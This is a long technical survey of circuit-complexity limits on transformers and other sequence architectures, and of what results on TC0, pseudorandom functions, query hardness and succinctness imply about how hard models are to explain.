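Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits of precision grows as any polynomial in $n$. Lookup tables no longer work at this precision, so Chiang's circuits do the arithmetic directly. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply and divide numbers with polynomially many bits, and can multiply $n$ of them together. They can also approximate exponentials and square roots by adding up the first terms of a power series.

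Adding floating-point numbers takes more care because their sizes can differ greatly. For example, the exact sum of $2^0$ and $2^{1000}$ has 1,001 binary digits. Chiang sorts the numbers into blocks of similar size and adds each block exactly. The blocks are so far apart in size that only the largest block's sum and the sign of the next can affect the rounded total.

Chiang also proved a version without rounding. It covers models with rational weights, no steps that rescale vectors, and idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Each layer multiplies the number of bits needed by at most about $n$, so if the position embeddings have $p$ bits, $L$ layers need on the order of $p\,n^L$ bits, which is still polynomial. For softmax attention with exact real numbers, the limit holds if the model's output is never too close to the boundary between yes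 and no. This condition is mild because the required margin shrinks exponentially as the text grows.

The TC0 theorems cover only one pass through the model, so they are consistent with an older result. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that a computer can. Their proof assumes unlimited precision and lets the model generate as many tokens as the computation needs, reading each one back before it produces the next. Chiang's exact version of the TC0 result suggests that these repeated passes are essential, since unlimited precision alone does not take that type of model out of TC0.

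### Fixed precision and temporal logic

Real models use numbers of fixed width, typically 16 or 32 bits, however long the text is, which makes them weaker on very long inputs. In the common half-precision format, for example, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format keeps only 11 significant binary digits. If a head adds up many equal contributions this way, the total eventually stops increasing. With a 32-bit running total, this happens at 16,777,216 instead.

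Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, worked out exactly what remains. They studied models with softmax attention to earlier positions and no position embeddings. These models recognise the same languages as a fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. The fragment has a single temporal operator, $\mathsf{P}$, which means "at some earlier position". For example,

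$$c \wedge \mathsf{P}\,(b \wedge \mathsf{P}\,a)$$

is true at a token *c* if a *b* came somewhere before it and an *a* somewhere before that *b*. The fragment can describe order in this way, but it cannot express parity or refer to the immediately preceding token.

The details of attention matter more at this level. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2024) shows that transformers whose heads each pick one position are equivalent to the full temporal logic, which can refer to the preceding token but still cannot express parity. The true limit for such models is therefore much lower than TC0. Position embeddings change the result again, so neither equivalence carries over directly to deployed models.

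### Five cups

Suppose a prompt lists many rearrangements of five cups and asks where each cup ends up. A circuit can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five cups, so a small fixed circuit can combine any two rearrangements. Combining 1,024 of them takes ten rounds. The task is therefore in NC1.

In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that it is also NC1-complete, so a method that solves it can solve every problem in NC1. The proof turns logic into shuffling. Suppose one list of moves produces the rearrangement $\sigma$ if statement $A$ is true and leaves the cups alone if $A$ is false, and another does the same with $\tau$ for statement $B$. To compute "$A$ and $B$", play the first list, then the second, then undo the first, then undo the second. If either statement is false, everything cancels. If both are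 true, the result is

$$\sigma\,\tau\,\sigma^{-1}\tau^{-1}.$$

Let $\sigma$ move the cups around the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let $\tau$ move them around the cycle 1→3→5→4→2→1. The result is 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is also a cycle through all five places, so the same construction works for the next AND. A NOT needs only one more rearrangement, and AND and NOT can express any formula. Each level of AND makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth $\log n$ gives a list of about $4^{\log n} = n^2$ moves, which is polynomial.

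The trick fails with four cups because nesting it three times always returns the cups to their original order. The four-cup task is in TC0.

If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could compose five-cup rearrangements for lists of every length, TC0 would equal NC1. Chiang gives another example, evaluating logical formulas. A transformer can check that the brackets in $(0 \wedge \neg 1) \vee (\neg 0 \wedge 1)$ match, but it cannot evaluate every such formula unless TC0 equals NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal list further problems that transformers cannot solve in general under weaker assumptions, such as that TC0 differs from P. These problems include systems of linear equations and some types of planning.

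All these limits concern what happens as inputs grow without bound, and they are weak at practical lengths. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Liu and colleagues showed that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough for tasks like the five-cup one. Each position first holds one rearrangement. After one layer it can hold the product of the last two, after two layers the last four, and so on. The number doubles with each layer, so 20 layers cover 1,048,576 rearrangements. Large language models often have more than 20 layers, so these limits do not rule out correct answers to prompts of that length, though training may not find such a solution.

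One of the limits depends on no unproved assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a proof by Allender that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which is given by the formula for the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Chiang's theorem places transformers in this version of TC0, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute the permanent of every matrix in one pass.

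### Is TC0 smaller than NC1?

As of early December 2026, no published proof appears to separate TC0 from NC1. The entry *TC0 wires* in an online catalogue of open problems still listed the question as open on 10 August. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (Göller and Manuel, 2026) treated a separation as hypothetical on 3 November.

AI systems have since solved several related problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October. One is a proof that random choices do not help algorithms whose memory is proportional to $\log n$, but none of the titles mentions a separation of TC0 from NC1.

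In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. The theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. Algebraic circuits can be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. On 3 December, he wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there are still no good approaches to P versus NP itself.

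*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 5 December that an OpenAI model had proved that ordinary circuits need more than linearly many gates to decide whether all the items in a list are different. The lower bound is $n$ times a power of $\log n$. However, a constant-depth circuit can solve this problem by comparing every pair of items, so the problem lies in AC0 and cannot separate TC0 from NC1.

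The remaining gap looks small in one respect. *TC0 wires* explains that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least

$$n^{1 + c^{-d}}$$

connections between gates to compute parity, with $c \approx 2.41$. If someone proved a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every $c$ above 1 and all large enough depths, TC0 and NC1 would be different. At depth 10, the known bound for parity is about $n^{1.00015}$, while $c = 1.1$ would give $n^{1.39}$.

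A known barrier makes it hard to prove that a problem lies outside TC0. Many proofs that a problem needs large circuits also provide an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random ones. But TC0 appears to contain functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random, so a proof of this type would probably fail for TC0. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalisation, a style of argument that should avoid the barrier.

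Most complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but recent results make such expectations less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical constraints. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, transformers would still lie in TC0, but this would not tell us whether they can track five cups as they are shuffled.

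### Parallel computation as the source of the limit

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallel computation. A transformer processes all positions of a text at once, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers and not on the length of the text. TC0 consists of the problems that enough processors can solve in constant time if they can count in a single step. Developers chose the transformer's parallel design because it makes training on large amounts of text fast. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits, which they call the "parallelism tradeoff". They also suggest, without evidence, that the restriction could help learning by narrowing what a model can learn.

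The same argument applies to other architectures. A threshold gate is a special case of a neuron in a feedforward network. Feedforward networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomially many neurons and limited precision lie in TC0 because threshold circuits can multiply and add at constant depth. The same reasoning covers graph networks, which sum over each node's neighbours for a fixed number of rounds. Grohe (2023), in *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks*, proved a non-uniform version of the result for graph networks that allows arbitrary real weights.

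It is less obvious that state-space models lie in TC0, because they process a text token by token. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba do so at logarithmic precision. The weights in Mamba's hidden attention contain products of matrices $A_k$, with one matrix per token. These matrices are diagonal, so multiplying them only requires multiplying ordinary numbers separately for each entry of the state. Threshold circuits can compute products of $n$ numbers at constant depth, and one more sum over positions gives the output. In S4 all the matrices are the same, so the product is a power of a single matrix, which can also be computed in TC0.

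Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained models on a version of the five-cup task that uses only the 60 rearrangements an even number of swaps can produce. This version is still NC1-complete. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew longer, while a simple recurrent network needed only one.

### Recurrent networks beyond TC0

The proof for Mamba fails if the matrices $A_k$ depend on the input and are not diagonal. A rearrangement of five cups can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying such matrices composes the rearrangements. A layer that can use these matrices as its $A_k$ can therefore compose a sequence of rearrangements, which is an NC1-complete problem.

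Several newer linear recurrent networks come close to this design. DeltaNet multiplies its state at each token by $I - \beta\, k k^\top$, where $k$ is a key of length 1 and $\beta$ is a number, both computed from the text. If $\beta = 2$ and $k$ has the entries $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, then

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two entries of the state. The original design kept $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which rules out swaps. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended the range to 2 in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so a later variant, DeltaProduct, can carry out a whole rearrangement per token by applying several of these matrices in a row. The developers of RWKV-7, another linear recurrent network, proved in 2025 that a fixed number of its layers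 can recognise every regular language, meaning any language that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Some of these languages are NC1-complete.

| Architecture | In TC0? |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer with a fixed number of layers | Yes |
| Feedforward or graph network of fixed depth | Yes |
| S4 and Mamba | Yes |
| Transformer with a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ | Not unless TC0 = NC1 |
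| LSTM | Not unless TC0 = NC1 |
| DeltaProduct and RWKV-7 | Not unless TC0 = NC1 |

Membership in TC0 therefore distinguishes transformers from some rival architectures, but not from Mamba. Having attention does not determine whether a model is in the class, since a transformer whose number of layers grows with the length of the text is also outside it.

The newer networks also weaken the parallelism argument. An LSTM applies a nonlinear function to its state at every token, so the obvious way to run it is one token at a time, which makes training slow. Linear networks can regroup their matrix products, because $(A_4A_3)(A_2A_1)$ equals $A_4(A_3(A_2A_1))$, so they can combine tokens in pairs, as in the five-cup circuit, and process a million tokens in 20 rounds. In theory this is less parallel than constant depth, but the difference may be small on real hardware, so an architecture can fall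 outside TC0 and still train efficiently on long texts.

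## From a complexity class to a limit on explanation

Membership in TC0 gives an upper bound on what a transformer can compute in one pass. It doesn't imply an explanation bound, which is a lower bound on how hard some model is to explain.

Taken alone, the TC0 theorem is mildly good news for interpretability, because narrowing a class of models can remove ones that are hard to explain but can't add any. If someone found a way to explain every function in TC0, it would work for every transformer, but it might fail for an LSTM, which can probably compute functions outside TC0. A class that contains only the functions "always yes" and "always no" is even more limited than TC0, and its functions are the easiest to explain.

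A bound needs the opposite kind of premise, namely that transformers are powerful enough to compute some function that is hard to explain.

### Every transformer as a sentence of logic

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved that for every transformer whose numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits, some sentence of logic gives the same yes-or-no answer as the transformer on every text of any length. The logic is first-order logic with majority quantifiers, or FO(M). Its variables stand for positions in the text, and $a(i)$ means that the token at position $i$ is an *a*. Formulas can compare positions and read the binary digits of a position's number. Besides the usual "there exists" ($\exists$) and "for all" ($\forall$), FO(M) has a quantifier $\mathsf{M}$, which means "for at least half of all positions".

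For texts made up of *a*'s and *b*'s, this sentence is true exactly when a run of *a*'s comes first and an equally long run of *b*'s follows:

$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{M}j.\,b(j)\;\wedge\;\neg\exists k,\ell.\,\big(a(k)\wedge b(\ell)\wedge \ell<k\big).$$

The first two parts require that at least half the tokens are *a*'s and at least half are *b*'s, so there must be equally many of each. The third forbids any *b* before an *a*. The text *aaaabbbb* passes all three. The text *aaabbbbb* fails the first part, and *baaaabbb* fails the third.

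The translation from a transformer to a sentence has four steps.

1. *Split the model into components.* There are only a few types: the embedding, the attention layer, the MLP layer and the output.
2. *Replace each component with a threshold circuit.* The proof that transformers lie in TC0 provides these circuits.
3. *Make the wiring regular.* Idle gates pad every circuit to the same size, a power of 2. If each block has 1,024 gates, for instance, dropping the last ten binary digits of 5,000 gives 4, so gate 5,000 belongs to block 4. A program can therefore work out any detail of the wiring in time proportional to $\log n$.
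4. *Describe the circuit in logic.* Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in 1990 that FO(M) can define exactly the problems that such regular circuits solve. A few position variables together name a gate. A formula says whether enough of the gate's inputs are 1, and further formulas inside it describe those inputs. The nesting stops after a fixed number of levels because the depth is constant.

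The theorem comes close to covering real models. It assumes that numerical precision grows with the length of the text, because an attention head with fixed precision cannot spread its weight evenly over arbitrarily long text. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that a head can spread its weight evenly over about 67 million tokens in the 16-bit half-precision format, but only about 2,000 in an 8-bit format.

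So if FO(M) is the explanation language and the budget is unlimited, no explanation bound holds for these transformers. But the FO(M) sentence need not be understandable. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that every part of such a sentence states a condition on the input, much like a branch of a decision tree, whereas a transformer's layers map between vectors with no fixed meaning. They speculate that this could help people interpret models, and leave the idea for others to explore. But in a sentence produced by the four steps above, most conditions would concern single bits in the arithmetic of the weights. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, and the sentence has to encode everything about them that affects the answer.

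A corollary of the theorem is that, on any input, a transformer's answer equals one binary digit of a quotient $\lfloor a/b \rfloor$, where first-order formulas define the whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and the position of the digit. The simple description "the model divides two numbers" is therefore true of every transformer classifier, but it doesn't explain any of them, because models differ only in how they construct $a$ and $b$.

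### Functions that look random

Even a small complexity class can contain functions that are hard to work out from their inputs and outputs alone. The standard examples are pseudorandom functions, which depend on a secret key. No efficient observer without the key can distinguish their outputs from random bits. The observer may choose the inputs in the strong version of the definition, but sees outputs only on random inputs in the weak version.

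Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, traces the history of pseudorandom functions in TC0, which begins with Naor and Reingold. In one of their constructions the key is a list of numbers $a_0, \dots, a_n$, the input is a string of bits $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the output is

$$F(x) = g^{\,a_0 \prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} a_i} \bmod p,$$

where $p$ is a prime and $g$ a fixed base. Take $p = 23$ and $g = 2$, whose powers repeat every 11 steps, and the key 3, 5, 4, 2. For the input 101, the exponent is 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, which leaves 8 after division by 11, and $2^8$ leaves 3 after division by 23. For 111 the exponent is 120, which leaves 10, and the output is 12. In practice $p$ has hundreds of digits. The function is in TC0 because both steps amount to multiplying many numbers together, which threshold circuits can do at constant depth.

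Its security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, someone who sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ for random $a$ and $b$ cannot efficiently distinguish $g^{ab}$ from a random power of $g$.

This does give a limit on explanation. If an efficient procedure could study examples and then predict new outputs even slightly better than chance, it would distinguish the function from a random one. The limit is unusually broad because the explanation may be any efficient program, in any language. But it concerns the computing time needed to find an explanation. The explanation itself can be short, since the formula and 129 numbers are enough for 128-bit inputs. Qian makes the same point about a newer function, where an exhaustive search could identify the key from a modest number of examples.

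Threshold gates are essential to this result. Linial, Mansour and Nisan showed in 1993 that an algorithm can learn any function in AC0, the class without such gates, from random examples in quasi-polynomial time ($n$ to a power of $\log n$). Grewal and Kumar's *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* gives an algorithm of similar speed for a larger class, whose gates can also test whether a sum is divisible by a given prime, but this algorithm may choose the inputs it learns from. Neither class can compute majority.

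Since TC0 is only an upper limit on transformers, a transformer must also be able to compute the function. For inputs of a fixed length it can. On whole numbers $x$, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-k+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-k)$$

equals 1 when $x \ge k$ and 0 otherwise, so two neurons replace a threshold gate. Once attention has gathered the input bits at one position, enough MLP layers can run any threshold circuit.

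### What the weights give away

The bound applies to an observer who sees only inputs and outputs. A researcher with the weights can also read intermediate values. If the model in the small example computes the exponent in a readable form, the researcher can record it for the inputs 000 and 100, which give 3 and 4. Dividing 4 by 3 modulo 11 gives 5, the second number in the key. The inputs 010 and 001 reveal the other two. These four runs give a complete causal explanation of the function, although at realistic sizes no efficient observer limited to inputs and outputs could predict it.

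A network might compute the same function in a scrambled form that hides the key even from someone who reads every weight. Cryptographers call this obfuscation, and it requires assumptions that the theorems about pseudorandom functions do not provide.

It is also unclear how a trained model would come to contain such a function. Training is an efficient procedure that works from examples, so a transformer trained only on a pseudorandom function's inputs and outputs would not learn to predict it either. Someone would have to write the weights by hand or reveal the key in the training data. This proof therefore does not show that trained models are opaque from outside, though they may be for other reasons.

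### The assumptions after November 2026

Each version of the argument holds only if its cryptographic assumption does. Naor and Reingold relied on the difficulty of the Diffie–Hellman problem or of factoring. Shor's quantum algorithm solves both efficiently, so their functions are opaque only to observers without quantum computers.

Lattice problems were meant to close this gap. In learning with errors (LWE), an observer sees random vectors $v$ and the numbers $v \cdot s + e$ modulo $q$, where $s$ is a secret vector and each $e$ is a small random error. Without the errors, anyone could find $s$ by solving linear equations. A function must give the same output each time it gets the same input, so Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen replaced the random errors with rounding and built pseudorandom functions that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute.

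Ring-LWE, a structured variant of LWE, uses polynomials instead of unrelated random vectors, which makes keys smaller and multiplication faster. Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2021) assumed that quantum computers cannot solve ring-LWE efficiently, and concluded that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can learn TC0, even if it can choose its inputs. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog objected to the usual argument for ring-LWE, which starts from the hardness of "ideal lattices". According to the blog, by then no expert would advocate relying on ideal lattices.

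On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of ring-LWE and the related module-LWE problem in quasi-polynomial time. The effect on deployed encryption is small so far. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the current US standards. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also explains that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

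The result matters more, however, for theorems about learning TC0, because they concern growth without bound. The ring-LWE assumption survives if read literally, because $n^{\log n}$ eventually exceeds every polynomial. But the main reason to believe it was that nobody knew a much faster attack, and CIRG expects improvements soon. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that ring-LWE and module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while unstructured LWE apparently still does. CIRG adds that Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the foundations of those systems.

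Qian's function, also from November, needs only the unstructured kind of lattice. The key is a vector $s$ and the input is a random matrix $M$. The function computes $Ms$ modulo a prime $q$, multiplies the result by a fixed matrix $T$, divides by $q$, rounds down and adds up the entries modulo $q$. Suppose that $q = 3$, $s = (1, 2)$ and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

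Then $Ms$ is (2, 1, 2) modulo 3, and $T$ turns it into (4, 1, 1). Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives (1, 0, 0), so the output is 1. The rounding discards information that an observer would need to solve for $s$. Qian proves that any efficient quantum algorithm that distinguishes the outputs from random numbers could be used to solve the hardest cases of two standard problems on general lattices. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorems. The function is pseudorandom only in the weak sense, meaning for random inputs, but this is enough to show that no efficient quantum learner can predict it from random examples. Within a month, the case for opaque functions in TC0 has therefore lost one basis and gained this one.

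### Questions that get harder with depth

A second argument starts from the questions people ask about a model's decisions. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose that one type of model is more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. They compare three types of yes-or-no classifier whose inputs are bits. The first is the perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The second is the free binary decision diagram, a generalised decision tree whose branches may merge. The third is the MLP with ReLU neurons.

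| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs change the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some $k$ of the inputs settle the answer by themselves? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs settle the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs left blank, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

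The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, and theorists believe its hardest members are harder than anything in NP or Σ₂ᵖ. The MLP is not the easiest model in any row, which agrees with common opinion. These questions concern post-hoc explanation, whereas Adolfi and colleagues ask about circuits inside a network.

The table doesn't distinguish shallow MLPs from deep ones, so Barceló and colleagues turn to parameterised complexity, which treats one quantity in a problem as small. For the first question with 1,000 inputs and $k = 5$, trying every set of five inputs takes about 8 trillion attempts. With $n$ inputs, the number grows like $n^k$. An algorithm that took $2^k n^2$ steps would need only 32 million, because $k$ would no longer appear in the exponent of $n$. For many problems no algorithm of this kind seems to exist, and theorists sort these problems into a hierarchy.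 In the version that suits neural networks, higher levels correspond to circuits with more successive layers of majority gates. Barceló and colleagues prove that the first question moves up this hierarchy as an MLP gains layers, and take this as evidence that shallow networks are more interpretable.

The proof assumes that the levels of the hierarchy differ. One argument for separations of this kind relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October. The refutation doesn't show that any levels coincide or make any question faster to answer in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

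Membership in TC0 doesn't help answer these questions. It requires a constant number of layers but lets the constant be 10 or 10,000, so it doesn't determine a model's level in the hierarchy. And TC0 describes how hard it is to compute a function on one input, while these questions are about many inputs at once. A perceptron, for example, is a single threshold gate whose weights may fit on one line of text, yet the counting question is #P-complete for it. This is also a reason not to treat a model as opaque just because a question about it is hard to answer. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the right definition of interpretability.

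### Opacity in other architectures

Both arguments fail the test of specificity because, like the results of Adolfi and colleagues, they carry over to any architecture with MLP layers. The construction with ReLU neurons uses attention only to gather the input, and a plain feedforward network doesn't need that step. Qian shows that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can compute the new pseudorandom function on a suitable grid of inputs, so efficient learners cannot learn those networks from random examples. Barceló and colleagues prove their results directly for MLPs.

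If being limited to TC0 makes any difference here, it makes transformers slightly easier to explain than architectures that can compute more. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, 2026) builds strong pseudorandom functions in NC1 from any one of three assumptions: ordinary LWE, its counterpart for single bits with random flips (LPN), or a weaker relative of the assumption behind Naor and Reingold's function (CDH). A recurrent network that can solve every problem in NC1 could compute these functions on inputs of any length, whereas a transformer with a fixed number of layers may not be able to.

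### Explanations that the class rules out

The TC0 theorem can still show that a proposed explanation is wrong. Suppose someone says that a model tracks five shuffled cups in a single pass by updating the arrangement after each move in turn. A fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of successive updates, so this explanation must fail on long lists of moves. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no other method available to the model works at every length either, and any explanation that says a single pass solves the task in general is false, even if it fits short tests well.

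Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, examined what transformers do instead. They studied machines with finitely many states that follow a rule

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state after $t$ symbols and $\sigma_t$ is the latest symbol. The obvious method takes $T$ steps for $T$ symbols. A shortcut is a family of networks whose number of layers grows more slowly than $T$.

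A transformer can compute parity with a one-layer shortcut. The obvious method keeps one bit, starting at 0, and flips it at every 1, so for 1011 the bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1. In the shortcut, a head attends equally to every position to count the 1s, and the MLP looks up whether the count, here 3, is odd. Constant depth is enough for a large family of machines because, by a theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, each of them can be built from counters that wrap around and memory cells that later symbols can overwrite. The exceptions involve groups of rearrangements like the one for the five cups.

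A transformer also needs very few layers to track a walker on a line of squares with a wall at each end. In one version of the construction, two layers are enough for a line of any length. Attention finds the last time the walker touched a wall, and the moves since then give the position.

Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, including the one for five cups, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. The models had at most 16 layers, too few to handle 100 symbols by applying the rule once in each layer. For the walker, some heads attended evenly and others picked out the latest contact with a wall, as in the construction. They did not work out the full mechanism of most models.

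If a model computes parity by keeping a running bit, the total number of 1s should not matter, but if it counts the 1s and then looks up the answer, it should fail on totals that were rare in training. The transformers' accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from the training value of one half, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM stayed at 100% in both tests. Someone who had seen only the transformers' near-perfect scores on data like the training data might have concluded that they kept a running bit, and so expected them to pass both tests.

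Training can also produce a cruder shortcut than the complexity class requires. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, used trees in which every node takes the majority value of the three nodes below it. On trees with 27 leaves, a four-layer transformer predicted the top value correctly in 79.7% of cases, and a network given only the proportion of 1s among the leaves scored 80.0%. The two stayed within 0.3 percentage points of each other up to 729 leaves, where both scored about 68%, so the transformer had apparently not used the tree's structure. Training it to report the values of intermediate nodes as well made its accuracy nearly perfect for 27 and 81 leaves, so the architecture was not the obstacle at those sizes.

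Liu, Ash and colleagues found a similar remedy for parity by training a transformer to write down each state before computing the next, and biasing its attention towards recent tokens. It then remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual proportions of 1s. The step-by-step explanation is correct for this model because it carries out the steps over many passes.

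## How much larger or slower an equivalent description must be

Transformers and Mamba are both in TC0, so membership in that class does not distinguish them. Some other theorems do, by showing that a recurrent network, automaton or logical formula that does exactly the same job as a transformer must be much larger, keep much more in memory or take longer to run. Many explanations translate a network into another formalism, as when a researcher extracts an automaton from it. These theorems are therefore explanation bounds, with the other formalism as the explanation language.

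### A small transformer that checks a long count

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study succinctness in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*. Succinctness is how much shorter a description of the same thing can be in one formalism than in another. They measure the size of a transformer, a formula or an automaton by the number of bits needed to write it down.

Each head in their model attends only to the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, some heads take the most recent and others the earliest. The model has no position embeddings, its numbers can have a fixed width, and it answers yes or no at the last token.

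The size gap comes from texts that count in binary. A simplified example lists the numbers from 0 to 15, each with its lowest digit first. Each digit takes four symbols: a two-bit column number, the letter *a* for a 0 or *b* for a 1, and the mark #. The number 0 is `00a#01a#10a#11a#` and the number 1 is `00b#01a#10a#11a#`. All 16 numbers take 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 symbols. A transformer can check that its input is exactly this text.

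1. *Gather each digit.* At every #, a few heads collect the letter and the two column bits just before it.
2. *Check the columns.* A head attends to the previous #, and the next layer tests whether the column number has gone up by one, or from 11 back to 00.
3. *Find the same digit in the previous number.* Another head scores each earlier # by how many column bits it shares with the current one:

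$$\mathrm{score}(i,j) = \sum_k \big(p_k(i)\,p_k(j) + (1-p_k(i))(1-p_k(j))\big),$$

where $p_k(i)$ is the $k$-th column bit at position $i$. The score is 2 only if both bits agree. Among the positions that score 2, the head takes the most recent, which belongs to the previous number.

4. *Check the addition.* Adding 1 always flips the lowest digit. It flips any other digit exactly when the digit before it has just gone from 1 to 0. From 3 (*bbaa*) to 4 (*aaba*), for example, the first two digits fall from *b* to *a*, the third rises to *b*, and the fourth stays the same.
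5. *Combine the results.* At the last token, a head attends to any # where a check failed. If there is none, the answer is yes. Further checks require the first number to be all *a* and the last to be all *b*, and forbid the highest digit from falling back to *a*, which would restart the count.

If each column number has $n$ bits, each number in the count has $2^n$ digits, and the count runs through $2^{2^n}$ numbers. Adding one bit to each column number adds only a few lookups and comparisons to the transformer, but it squares the length of the count.

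The paper's more general construction replaces the digits with square tiles in a grid $2^n$ columns wide, where neighbouring tiles must match along their shared edges. The same two lookups, to the previous cell and to the same column in the previous row, are enough to check every edge. Such a grid can record any computation that uses $2^n$ cells of memory, including counting in binary, with one row for each step.

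### The size gaps

A finite automaton reads a text one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If it accepts any text at all, it accepts one with fewer symbols than it has states. This is because a longer text takes it through some state twice, and it would still accept the text without the symbols read between those two visits. An automaton that accepts only the counting text therefore needs more states than the text has symbols.

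A recurrent network whose state consists of $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each is an automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. If a task requires an automaton with at least $N$ states, the network's state must therefore have at least $\log_2 N$ bits. The table gives these minimum sizes for the simplified counting text.

| Bits in a column number | Symbols in the text | States in an automaton | Bits in a recurrent state |
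| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 256 | 257 | 9 |
| 3 | 10,240 | 10,241 | 14 |
| 4 | 6,291,456 | 6,291,457 | 23 |
| 5 | about 9.6 × 10¹¹ | about 9.6 × 10¹¹ | 40 |
| 10 | about 2 × 10³¹² | about 2 × 10³¹² | 1,038 |
| 20 | about 10³¹⁵⁶⁶⁰ | about 10³¹⁵⁶⁶⁰ | 1,048,601 |

The transformer grows polynomially in $n$, the recurrent state exponentially, and the automaton doubly exponentially. The bound for recurrent networks also covers Mamba with fixed-width numbers, which is a recurrent network in this sense. The gap between transformers and linear temporal logic is also exponential. A temporal formula that accepts at least one text accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the formula's size, so a formula for the counting text must have size roughly $2^n$ or more.

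These gaps are the largest possible for temporal logic and automata. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that every transformer of the type they study has an equivalent temporal formula at most exponentially larger and an equivalent automaton at most doubly exponentially larger. Every value in such a transformer fits in polynomially many bits, so only exponentially many different vectors can occur. The formula can treat each vector as a separate case and describe only which position each head selects. An earlier translation gave formulas of doubly exponential size. In the other direction, every temporal formula has an equivalent transformer that is only polynomially larger.

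### How far the size bound limits explanation

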